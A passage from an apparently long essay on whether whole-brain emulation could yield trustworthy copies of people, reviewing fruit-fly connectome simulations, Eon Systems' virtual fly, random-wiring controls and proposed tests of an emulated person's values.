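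To study grooming, the researchers stimulated the model's counterparts of the antennal touch neurons that make a real fly brush its antennae with its forelegs. The model identified the main neurons already known to turn this touch into a command to groom. It also predicted that two groups of touch neurons would affect one of these neurons very differently, although both connect to it directly, with 103 and 78 synapses. Recordings from living flies confirmed that only the first group activates it strongly. In the model, the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the target, which cancels out its direct effect, so counting direct synapses alone would not have predicted the difference.

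The model produced activity in the neurons that would normally cause eating and grooming movements, but it had no mouth or legs to make them.

### What the accuracy figure measures

Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91 percent were correct. The predictions were about particular neurons, such as whether a type of neuron responds to water or whether switching it off makes a fly less likely to extend its proboscis. None were about how a fly behaves as it moves around.

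Most of the predictions came from a single experiment, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one at a time, and watched the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95 percent. But only 14 types made the proboscis extend, so someone who predicted "no movement" every time would have scored

92 ÷ 106 ≈ 87 percent.

The model still did much better than that guess would suggest, finding ten of the 14 types with only one false positive. Outside this experiment, 84 percent of its predictions were correct.

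Some of the model's errors involved chemistry that the map leaves out. A type of neuron called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies, but the model predicted almost no effect. The researchers suspected that Usnea neurons work through neuropeptides, so in those cells only, they blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides. This reduced feeding in the same way as silencing the cells. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. That makes the model unsuitable for circuits in which constant inhibition matters.

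In the model, the fly's dislike of bitter food depends on another assumption about chemistry. The chemical glutamate excites some fly neurons and inhibits others, and researchers cannot yet tell which it does at each connection across the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it always excites, bitter tastes no longer inhibited feeding. A copy with perfect wiring could therefore lose the fly's dislike of bitter food because of a mistake about how neurons respond to one chemical.

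### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up whose team includes Shiu, released a video of this brain model controlling a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), said the virtual fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Futurism put the accuracy of its motor behaviour at 95%. Both figures match results from the 2024 experiments on the model without a body, and neither measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

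Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system works. The body is NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints that other researchers had already built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine calculates how the body moves and what it touches. The brain and body exchange signals in a repeating cycle.

1. An event in the virtual world activates chosen sensory neurons. If a leg or the proboscis touches sugar, the software activates sugar-sensing neurons. If virtual dust builds up, it activates the antennal touch neurons.
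2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the activity spreads through its connections.
3. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. One type sets the forward speed, two others steer, and others start grooming. MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers turn these signals into joint movements, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the cycle begins again.

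Each simulated second has about 67 cycles, which Eon says may be too few for some behaviours. In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off the dust, walks on and eats.

The cycle is a genuine closed loop, but only some of it comes from measurements of flies.

| Part of the system | Source |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Microscope images of one fly's brain |
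| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Software predictions from the images |
| Electrical properties, the same for every neuron | Earlier experiments and models, plus one tuned number |
| Visual system | A separate model that combines wiring data with training on a task |
| Shape of the body and its joints | X-ray scan of another fly |
| Which neurons sense sugar or dust, and which control each behaviour | Published experiments on flies |
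| How strongly a sensation activates neurons, and how much their output changes speed or direction | Eon's team, by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, because an observer can learn a lot from their positions about where the car will go. But Eon's fly has trained controllers in place of a real fly's nerve cord. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, a study of the nerve cord, found that descending neurons rarely connect directly to motor neurons. Circuits in the cord do much of the processing between them.

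The controllers also make the brain model hard to judge. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that a body model with built-in balance and gait can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step. The body could therefore hide faults in the brain, which is a problem for premise 3, that people can check a copy before they give it power. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few simple rules could have produced much the same video. Critics suspect that a random network might work as well as the fly's, or that even a worm's might, as in the "digital sphinx" described in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*.

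### What the virtual fly lacks

Eon is much more cautious in its technical account than in its announcement. It calls the visual activity shown in the video "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object can activate escape neurons, but Eon had not yet connected these to an escape movement in the body. Eon used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons.

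The virtual fly also largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes. Eon notes that real flies respond differently to the same stimulus depending on hunger, arousal, mating and what they have recently sensed. Andregg acknowledges that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories and that nobody scanned the original fly's body, but still calls the virtual fly "a real uploaded animal".

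Andregg presents the fly as a step towards human copies that would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". The demonstration is evidence that engineers can connect a brain map to a moving body, but it provides almost no evidence about values, because the model leaves out most of what makes a fly want food at one time and ignore it at another. It also does not copy an individual fly, because the brain and body come from different flies and the walking controllers imitate real flies in general.

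According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, when Eon announced the fly, it had not released the code linking the brain to the body, and it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. In its technical account, Eon promised a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is. As of early December 2026, it appeared to have published neither the framework nor a later version of the fly.

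Others have continued the work with better maps. On 3 September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now try to control virtual legs through the fly's own circuits. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games.

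In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title, which seems to play a virtual-reality rhythm game, had trained heavily on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, people had added a flexible trained controller to the connectome, and the controller could produce much of the behavior by itself. Mineault considers a full loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem.

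### Local loops in the body

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in June, presents a map that shows more clearly what a model of the brain alone leaves out. The map covers the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, with about 160,000 neurons. Earlier maps covered the two separately, so researchers could trace only a minority of the neurons that run between them. Software drew the first version, and 155 people corrected its errors over about three and a half years.

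The researchers wanted to know which neurons have the most control over the body. They therefore calculated an "influence" score for every pair of neurons, about 24 billion in all. The calculation starts by giving the first neuron a steady signal. Each neuron downstream then receives a share of that signal according to this weight:

weight = synapses from one neuron ÷ all synapses onto the receiving neuron

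Suppose neuron A supplies 20 of neuron B's 100 incoming synapses, and B supplies 30 of neuron C's 100. A signal of 1 in A produces 0.2 in B and

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

in C. The calculation adds up all the routes between two neurons, including loops, until the activity settles. The researchers then took logarithms so that they could compare very strong and very weak influences on one scale.

Effector neurons move muscles, release hormones or act on internal organs. Most groups of effector neurons receive their strongest influence from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. For example, the neurons that move the pharynx, part of the fly's throat, are most strongly influenced by sensors in the pharynx. When the pharynx moves, it stimulates those sensors, so the neurons and sensors form a loop. Almost every part of the body has similar loops.

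Weaker long-distance connections coordinate the loops. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the neurons that move the pharynx, and might slow feeding when the crop fills too fast. Other connections run through descending neurons and through ascending neurons, which carry signals from the nerve cord to the brain. Bates and colleagues sorted these neurons into groups and linked many of the groups to a behaviour, such as walking, feeding or responding to threats. They counted 1,316 descending neurons, more than the 1,031 effector neurons, which suggests that the brain's output is far more detailed than the few commands Eon used.

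Two central brain regions had unusually little influence on effector neurons: the central complex, which handles navigation, and the mushroom body, where flies learn which smells to seek or avoid. Bates and colleagues propose that these regions supervise certain behaviours but are not essential for most actions. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, Anita Devineni, a biologist who did not work on the map, says the organs mostly control themselves, with gentle nudges from further away.

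But a low score does not mean that a region is unimportant. Influence falls with each extra step between neurons, so regions deep in the brain tend to score low on effector neurons even if they determine the fly's choice. The scores are based on the number of synapses and don't account for their strength or whether they excite or inhibit. The researchers had identified the cells on both sides of only 18 percent of the synapses, and they say the scores are no substitute for experiments. Rachel Wilson, one of the project's leaders, told The Transmitter that it is "kind of a mystery" how regions with such weak connections have such a big influence on behaviour.

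The idea of supervision has some independent support, because damage to the central complex or mushroom body has limited and specific effects on fly behavior. But for the safety proposal, a supervisor could matter more than the circuits it supervises. If a person's conscience worked this way, it might play no part in moving their legs but still determine whether they walked away from someone in trouble.

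### What a copy of the brain alone would leave out

The most obvious omission is the nerve cord, which has about 20,000 neurons, one in eight of the total. Without it, a fly emulation would lack many of the local loops for the legs, wings and abdomen, although loops for the eyes, antennae and mouthparts lie partly in the brain. It would also lose most of the input to some 1,850 ascending neurons. Engineers could stimulate the ends of these neurons in the brain, but would need to know what signals a working cord and body would send.

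Some of those signals concern internal organs. Bates and colleagues found an ascending neuron that appears to carry information from oxygen sensors in the abdomen to brain cells that release insulin-like hormones, which help regulate feeding. Other neurons carry signals from the reproductive tract to brain cells involved in mating and egg-laying. A virtual body with only joints and muscles would produce none of these signals.

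The brain's outputs also do more than move muscles. One descending neuron connects to motor neurons that power the wings and to brain cells that release corazonin, a hormone that frees stored energy. The neuron could therefore increase flight power and release the energy needed for it at the same time. If an emulation passed on only the wing command, the virtual fly might take off without the chemical changes that normally accompany flight, and its brain would receive none of their effects.

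Losing the body could also change what the fly learns. Pain sensors in the legs connect to dopamine neurons in the mushroom body, and those neurons seem able to teach the fly which smells are safe. An output neuron that learns to respond to safe smells is wired so that it could inhibit another neuron that makes the fly back away from threats. A brain-only copy might keep what the original had learned if the scan captured the changed synapses. But without pain signals from the legs, it could not learn new dangers in the same way. If something similar is true of people, an inaccurate body would threaten premise 2, that the copy keeps its values, because the copy would learn the wrong lessons from it.

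Even this "embodied" map does not include the fly's body. The researchers removed the legs and proboscis before preserving the tissue, then dissected out the brain and nerve cord. They worked out which nerve served which organ partly by matching neurons to earlier maps. Running the map with a body would still require separate models of the muscles, gut and blood.

### From flies to people

Vertebrates have local feedback loops in the spinal cord and brainstem, so part of the fly's design is probably shared. A scan of a human brain would include the brainstem and its loops but not the spinal cord. The cord holds less than a tenth of a percent of a person's neurons, while the fly's nerve cord holds about 12 percent of the fly's. People with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck lose the brain's connection to most of the cord's loops, but show no sign of becoming ruthless or dishonest. So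 the importance of local loops in flies is a good reason to expect a brain-only human emulation to move badly, but only weak evidence that it would have different values.

Mammals can also do a surprising amount without the brain regions most associated with thought. Move the Needle's *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) describes mice that Stanford researchers bred to lack most of the cortex and hippocampus. The mice could walk and explore, and only closer tests revealed problems with memory and fine coordination. This resembles the division of labour that Bates and colleagues suggest for flies. But the mice had lacked these regions since early development, so other parts of the brain may have taken over some of their functions. Wilson says it is unclear whether humans have centralised decision-making and, if so, when it evolved.

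The success of the fly brain model may be harder to repeat in people. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next and that their wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same basic strength and still predicted how a fly would respond to sugar. In a person, differences in synapse strength presumably store much of what that person has learned, including whom they trust and what they consider unfair. A human model that treated all synapses alike might reproduce reflexes common to everyone but not what makes that person different from others.

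Individual flies behave somewhat differently, and Bates and colleagues recorded one such difference in their fly before dissecting it. In a Y-shaped maze, the fly turned right in 70 percent of 582 choices, which put it at the 97th percentile for handedness among 1,095 flies. Anyone who builds a running model from the map could check whether the model also prefers the right. This would be a small test of whether the model copies that individual, because a generic fly model should show no such preference.

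### Behaviour with and without a body

A brain model without a body can reproduce short reactions whose circuits run directly from a sensation to a command, such as reaching for sugar or starting to brush the antennae. Some rhythms also seem possible without a body. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that when researchers modeled the nerve cord from its wiring and stimulated its descending neurons, the motor neurons began to fire rhythmically without any training. The cord can apparently produce the basic alternation for walking without feedback from legs, though a fly crossing rough ground still has to adjust each step.

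Longer sequences of movement are more likely to need a body. A fly covered in dust cleans its head first, then works back along its body. Zhang, Guo and Simpson (2020), in *Spatial Comparisons of Mechanosensory Information Govern the Grooming Sequence in Drosophila*, used two beams of light to activate touch-sensitive bristles on different parts of the body at once. The ratio of the two signals determined which part the fly cleaned first. A model without a body could start a single grooming movement, but to get the order right it would need signals that changed as legs swept the dust away. Steering towards food also needs sensory signals that change as the fly moves.

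These behaviours need a body that moves and touches things, which existing models can largely supply. Whether the fly wants to eat depends on its internal state. Shiu and colleagues note that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to, while thirst changes how the water-sensing neurons respond. Before testing how living flies reacted to water, the researchers kept them in a dry chamber for three hours. In the model, they chose how strongly to activate the taste neurons, so they set the animal's hunger or thirst by hand without modelling either.

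Eon's fly has the same gap, because it has joints and muscles but no working crop or gut. More realistic legs would help it reach the banana, but it still couldn't sense when it had eaten enough. Eon could add a virtual crop that made the sugar neurons less responsive as it filled. To do this accurately, somebody would have to measure in living flies how far the response falls, how quickly it recovers, and which other neurons hunger affects.

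## How to tell a faithful copy from one that only behaves like the original

Premise 3 is that other people can check a copy's values before they give it power. The trained controllers that can hide faults in a virtual fly's brain are one case of a wider problem for this premise. Testers would have to work out from what an emulated person said and did whether the original's values were behind that behavior.

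### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington showed that realistic movement can prove little about whether a copy is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly, so that signals travel around the combined system in a loop.

1. On the fly's body, 148 sensors measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles are changing.
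2. Each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons receives a random mixture of these readings. The model makes no distinction between neurons that detect touch in a real worm and neurons that detect chemicals.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's 302 neurons, whose connections have fixed strengths based on synapse counts.
4. A separate artificial network, the decoder, compresses the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and turns them into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs.

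The researchers trained only the decoder. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and learns to favour those that score well. Actions scored well when they matched the leg movements of real flies. The virtual fly learned to walk with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

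The fly could walk because all the learning took place in the decoder. As the legs step, the sensor readings and the activity of the worm's neurons rise and fall in a cycle. The decoder receives a scrambled but regular signal that depends on where the legs are, and can learn which command to send at each point in the cycle. The worm's wiring only has to pass on enough of the signal. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have done equally well, and they call their own model "biologically meaningless".

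eLife published the paper with its peer reviews in August 2026. The editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. One reviewer complained that the researchers had not tested their claim about random networks, and suggested shuffling the worm's connections or replacing them with a random network. The reviewer also pointed out that imitating a stretch of walking may be an easy task. Another reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have been using real rhythm-producing circuits in the worm's wiring, in which case the model would not be entirely meaningless.

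A third reviewer asked how the researchers could have known that their model was useless if they had not built it that way. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, would anything in the results have shown whether the model was good? The makers of an emulated person would have the same problem, because they would be trying to build a faithful copy and could not rely on an obvious absurdity to recognize a bad one.

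Philip Shiu of Eon partly accepted the criticism, telling The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and might be better described as a digital twin or an embodied model. Signals from Eon's brain model determine when the fly walks, grooms or eats, so its wiring does affect its behavior. But the sphinx shows that a video of realistic walking is not enough to establish this.

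### Comparing real wiring with random wiring

A month after the reviews appeared, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, ran a similar control on models with no trained parts. They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with connection strengths fixed by synapse counts, and activated them through two neurons that make a fly walk forwards. For each fly, they also built at least 30 rewired networks. Some kept only the number of connections, while others also kept features such as how many connections each neuron had and which leg it served.

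Many of the rewired networks produced rhythms as strong as the real ones, but they alternated opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint, less well. Guan and colleagues scored each network by how strongly the signals to opposing muscles alternated. A score of 1 would be perfect alternation, and a negative score means that both muscles tend to contract together. The real wiring scored 0.31 in one fly and 0.17 in the other, while the best rewired networks scored 0.14 and 0.08. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscles, the score fell below zero, although each motor neuron still received almost the same amount of input.

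So rhythm is poor evidence that a model has the right wiring, and coordination is better evidence. But the models had no body or sensory feedback, and the result depends on assuming that glutamate inhibits these neurons. In earlier simulations, the real wiring lost its advantage over some rewired networks when the researchers assumed that glutamate excites the neurons.

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that rewired versions of a model of a fly larva's brain reproduced its overall response as long as they kept the number and strength of each neuron's connections. But the route that particular inputs took depended on the exact wiring. In people, many different brains may be able to produce ordinary politeness and competence, so a useful test of an emulated person would look for behaviour that a slightly wrong brain could not produce.

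Examining a model's internal activity can also help. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) compares two trained controllers for a virtual fly, one built on the fly's connectome and one on a random network. Sensory, central and motor neurons showed distinct patterns of activity in the connectome controller, while activity in the random one was almost uniform. But the random network matched the connectome only in its numbers of neurons and connections, so one that kept more of the connectome's structure might have shown distinct patterns too.

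The choice of shuffle can even reverse the result. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated animals for 600 generations in a world where they had to find food. Some had brains based on a simplified fly connectome and others had randomised versions of it. By the end, the animals with randomised brains were doing better, because ordinary shuffling had created shortcuts from smell to movement. In the connectome, about 0.01 percent of the output from the smell neurons went directly to the neurons that command movement, compared with more than 10 percent in the shuffled brains.

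Park then shuffled only the wiring in the interior of the brain, keeping every connection that left a sensory neuron or entered a movement neuron. On average, the real connectome and the shuffled brains did about equally well. Adding shortcuts to the real connectome improved its performance in all ten repetitions. The earlier comparison had therefore measured the links between brain and body more than the wiring in between.

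### Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

Even a model with the correct wiring can have the wrong connection strengths and still behave correctly in familiar situations. Take the person from the earlier example whose pity depends partly on a tightening in the chest, b, as well as on the sight of someone in pain, s. Suppose that the person helps whenever the activity of a certain neuron exceeds 5, and that two copies calculate this activity differently:

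Copy A: activity = 0.8s + 0.2b

Copy B: activity = 0.2s + 0.8b

In a normal body, the tightening always matches the sight, so the copies behave identically. They behave differently only when the body model fails to supply the tightening.

| Situation | s | b | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in mild pain, normal body | 4 | 4 | 4 (does not help) | 4 (does not help) |
| Someone in severe pain, normal body | 10 | 10 | 10 (helps) | 10 (helps) |
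| Someone in severe pain, no tightening in the chest | 10 | 0 | 8 (helps) | 2 (does not help) |

Any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the first two rows. If s and b always rose and fell together, recording the original for another year would not narrow the weights down. One experiment that separated the signals would be enough to determine them. If the original's neuron reached 8 when s was 10 and b was 0, the weight on s must be 0.8. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise warn that passive recordings of real brains often cannot determine a model's parameters, and they call for experiments that deliberately disturb the brain.

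Living animals show this ambiguity too. The neurons that control part of a crab's stomach produce much the same rhythm in every healthy crab, but Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the underlying properties vary two- to sixfold. The crabs all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity. The rhythm collapses only under extreme conditions, and it does so differently in different animals. A model could therefore reproduce a healthy crab's rhythm without matching that crab's underlying properties.

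### What a connectome and recordings can determine

A connectome removes much of the ambiguity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this with pairs of artificial networks. One, the teacher, stood in for a brain. The other, the student, had the same wiring but did not start with the teacher's settings for individual neurons, such as how readily each one responds. They trained the student to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Those predictions were much better than chance, but predictions from students without the teacher's wiring failed.

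The number of neurons they had to record depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the network's size. This helps anyone hoping to copy a human brain, because nobody can record tens of billions of neurons at once. But a person's brain activity in ordinary life may not contain the patterns that would appear if someone offered them absolute power. The student network also had a perfect copy of the wiring, which no scan would provide. Some recording is still necessary, because the wiring often leaves a network's activity undetermined even when the network performs a known task, according to Beiran's talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*.

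*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a similar result for a real brain. Researchers built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it on a visual task, and it predicted which direction of motion certain neurons would respond to. With the same wiring but random settings for the neurons and synapses, the model still predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but did poorly on motion. Training on the task with only a coarse map of which cell types connect also gave poor predictions. So training can correctly fill in the settings missing from a wiring map if the map is detailed enough and the task resembles what the circuit evolved to do.

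*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish, so the researchers knew its true wiring. A model fitted without wiring data included false connections within one group of neurons, which accounted for activity that really came from another group. When the researchers pushed this model into an extreme state, it oscillated in a way the simulated fish did not. A second model, fitted with data on which connections were possible but not on their strengths, recovered the strengths fairly accurately and responded correctly to the same push.

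These results depend on the map itself, which may be less reliable than assumed. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, compared nine maps of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. The maps came from four flies, some mapped in more than one way. For one fly, changing the software that detects synapses changed the mapped wiring by about 80 percent of the difference between the two most similar flies. Errors of that size in human scans could blur the differences between one person's brain and another's.

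Yad and Nabila also trained models on these maps to remember a direction. The models were typically accurate to about one degree, but changing every connection strength by 1 percent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Most models performed no better than chance when moved to another fly's map. Training with random disturbances made them sturdier but less accurate. A real fly's compass drifts only gradually in the dark, so the models had learned a much more fragile way to do the task than the fly's.

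### How gap-filling weakens the safety case

The original argument for trusting an emulated person was that copying the mechanism also copies the values. One critic of emulation research says that every part supplied by machine learning weakens this argument, because that part did not come from the person and there is no particular reason to expect it to contain any of the person's values. It is also much easier to train a system to be useful than to be good. The critic imagines an emulation that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds at a time but learns from experience by an inhuman method, and so becomes steadily more alien.

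How much a trained part weakens the case depends on what its makers trained it to do. If they fitted the strength of a mapped synapse to recordings from the same brain, they were estimating something real, and the zebrafish example suggests they might get it approximately right. Training a part until the emulation succeeds at a job is much riskier, because any mechanism that does the job will score well. Training it until the emulated person seems kind may be worst of all, because kind behaviour would then be much weaker evidence that the scan captured the original's kindness.

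### The interface between brain and body

Makers would be most tempted to use training for the connections between brain and body, because measurements are scarcest there. Brunton and colleagues say that even in flies, researchers know too little about how motor neurons produce forces in the body and how sensory neurons respond to what happens in it. In a human, the makers would also need to know how thousands of nerve fibres from the heart and gut respond to changes in those organs, and how each hormone affects neurons throughout the brain.

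Suppose the scan missed part of what made a woman recoil from cruelty. The emulation's makers might then train the links from its virtual body to its brain until its behaviour matched old recordings of her. The links could learn to produce nausea whenever a scene resembled a cruel act in the recordings. The emulation would pass tests based on similar scenes and sincerely report feeling sick. But if it had to sign an order that would harm people it never saw, the links might not respond to the situation, and it would feel no nausea.

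Supporters of emulation can answer that interfaces are measurable. Guan and colleagues used no trained interface. They activated known neurons and read the output from motor neurons, which they identified by the muscles those neurons serve. Brunton and colleagues are themselves optimistic that a carefully grounded virtual animal is possible. Many errors may also be harmless. A trained controller that turns the intention to walk into steps may give an emulated person a strange gait without affecting their values, as the studies of spinal injury suggest.

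This answer works well for legs, but less well for speech and for signals from the organs, which affect mood and motivation. Testers would learn about an emulated person's values mostly from what the person said. A decoder trained to turn brain activity into the original's way of speaking might also learn the original's opinions. It would then be like the language model trained on a diary, but placed between the brain model and everyone who talked to it, so the speech they heard could misrepresent what the emulated person wanted.

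A version of the random-network control could expose this. The makers would attach the same speech decoder to a model of someone else's brain, or to one with shuffled connections. If the resulting speech still expressed the original person's views, those views were in the decoder. Park's results suggest trying several kinds of shuffle, because the outcome could depend on which connections near the interface each one left intact.

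### Tests of value fidelity

No existing emulation has human values, so nobody has tried to test whether an emulation preserves a person's values. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field lacks standard criteria even for simpler kinds of faithfulness. They recommend checking how an emulation behaves in a body and responds to disturbances, as well as how well it predicts neural activity. The same ideas suggest several tests for an emulated person.

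**Comparison with the original.** Detailed scanning destroys the brain, so the makers would have to collect the original's answers beforehand. They could ask her to decide several hundred moral dilemmas, keep the answers away from everyone building the copy, and then ask the copy. Since people are inconsistent, they should also ask the original each question twice. If she agreed with herself 85 percent of the time, a perfect copy should agree with her about 85 percent of the time. With 200 dilemmas, the standard error of the copy's score would be

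√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The copy's agreement would therefore have to fall to around 80 percent before testers could be fairly confident that something was wrong. A change affecting one decision in a thousand would escape them entirely.

The copy might also remember the questions and repeat the original's answers from memory, even if it no longer cared about the reasons for them. Lo-fi emulation avoids this problem because it leaves the original alive, so testers could give both of them new dilemmas on the same day. But the two would start to diverge once their experiences differed, and both might say one thing and do another.

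**Responses to disturbance.** Before the scan, researchers could measure how the original's choices changed when she was tired, hungry, frightened or slightly drunk, then put the copy's body model into the same states. This would separate signals that normally occur together, as in the example of copies A and B, and would test both the brain and the interface. Makers could also change all the connection strengths by 1 percent, as Yad and Nabila did. An honest person's honesty should survive that change, so if the copy's did not, it probably came from delicate tuning rather than a copied mechanism.

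Ethics would limit this test, because researchers could not starve or terrify a volunteer badly enough to learn how she behaved at her worst. The test could also miss two errors that cancel out. If the brain model responded too weakly to a stress hormone and the body released too much of it, the copy would look normal until its makers corrected one of the errors.

A copy that has only learned to imitate the original should do worst in situations unlike any in its training data. Testers could invent problems that the original never faced, such as how to divide resources between copies of the same person, but they wouldn't know what she would have decided. She might have left a prediction, but people often predict their own behavior wrongly. Testers could check whether the copy answered as an ordinary human might, but a copy with a different person's character would also pass. They could learn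 more by asking the copy for its reasons, then changing the facts those reasons depended on to see whether its decision changed.

**Long runs.** A copy could pass all these tests in its first week and change later. If it ran a thousand times faster than life, testers could observe ten subjective years in

10 × 365 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 3.7 days.

The makers would still have to distinguish a fault from ordinary growth, since the original would also have changed in ten years. They could start several copies from the same state and give some of them a slightly different body model. If copies with different body models diverged much faster than copies with the same one, the makers would know that their choice of body model was shaping the person's values. They would not learn which body model was right, or notice a fault that all the models shared.

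A trial also could not cover the whole working life that Salamon's example imagines. At the same speed, 400 subjective years of testing would use up nearly five months of a four-year lead but cover only a tenth of the 4,000 years the emulated researchers would have for their work. Testers would have to repeat the checks while the emulated people worked, and be able to stop them if the results changed.

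## What body an emulated human would need

The makers of an emulated person need to know which signals a living body sends to the brain before they can choose a body model. A list of those signals, with the size and speed of each, would turn much of the dispute about embodiment into an engineering specification. Biologists can already fill in parts of the list.

### Nerves from the skin, muscles and organs

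Fine touch is one of the better-measured sensory channels. *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) estimates that about 230,000 nerve fibres carry it from a young adult's skin, including 17,000 from each palm. People lose 5 to 8 percent of these fibres per decade, or roughly a quarter to a third between the ages of 25 and 75, so a body model probably doesn't need exactly the right number. The estimate of 230,000 leaves out slower fibres that respond to stroking, which seem to matter more for affection than for handling objects.

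The muscles signal mainly through spindles, small sensors of stretch. *Muscle spindle function in healthy and diseased muscle* gives a rough figure of 50,000 spindles for the whole body. *Critical Review of Transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation* lists speeds of 33 to 75 metres per second for the fibres that carry fine touch, so a touch on the toe of someone 1.7 metres tall takes roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain. A virtual body should imitate such delays in signals from muscle and skin, because the copied brain has learned to move with them.

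Signals from the organs are slower. Most fibres in the vagus nerve lack an insulating sheath and conduct at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, so a signal from half a metre away takes between a quarter of a second and a second. *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure* estimates that the nerve contains about 112,000 fibres at the neck, based on samples from seven donors. About 80 percent of vagal fibres are sensory, which would mean some 90,000 sensory fibres in each of a person's two vagus nerves. The gut also has sensory fibres that run through the spinal cord. According to *Learning of food preferences*, they are about as numerous as the vagal ones below the diaphragm and are generally thought to carry pain.

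These numbers are small by computing standards. Fine touch and the two vagus nerves together account for about 410,000 fibres, less than half of the million or so in one optic nerve. Finding out what each fibre responds to is much harder. *Laterality, sexual dimorphism, and human vagal projectome heterogeneity shape neuromodulation* found between 21 and 15,646 unsheathed fibres per bundle in eight bundles from human vagus nerves, so engineers could not assume a standard layout.

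A scan of the brain alone would help little. Wang and Chang describe how the cell bodies of these sensory neurons lie in clusters outside the brain, so the scan would capture only the far ends of their fibres. The makers could also scan the clusters and nerves and trace the fibres back to their organs, but they would still have to record from some of the fibres while the person was alive to learn how the fibres responded.

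### Signals from the gut and the blood

The gut signals a meal at several speeds. Some cells in its lining connect directly to vagal neurons and affect them within milliseconds, as Nowacka, Śniegocki and Ziółkowska (2026) explain in *From Epithelial Sensing to Visceral Pain*. According to *Enteroendocrine cell regulation of the gut-brain axis*, hunger-related neurons in the brain respond less than 30 seconds after nutrients enter the gut, while gut hormones take minutes to affect them.

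The fast route also carries details about what was eaten. In animal experiments, gut cells used one chemical messenger for sugar and another for artificial sweetener, and blocking the first changed how much the animals preferred sugar. A body model that reduced eating to a single measure of fullness would lose this distinction.

Blood oxygen and glucose look easier to model, because healthy people keep both within narrow limits and simple equations can track them. But the brain receives more information than the levels themselves. Wang and Chang point out that thin air and a pause in breathing can both lower blood oxygen but trigger different reflexes, and biologists don't know how the nervous system distinguishes them. A generic model would probably be enough for someone who never climbed a virtual mountain or held their breath for long.

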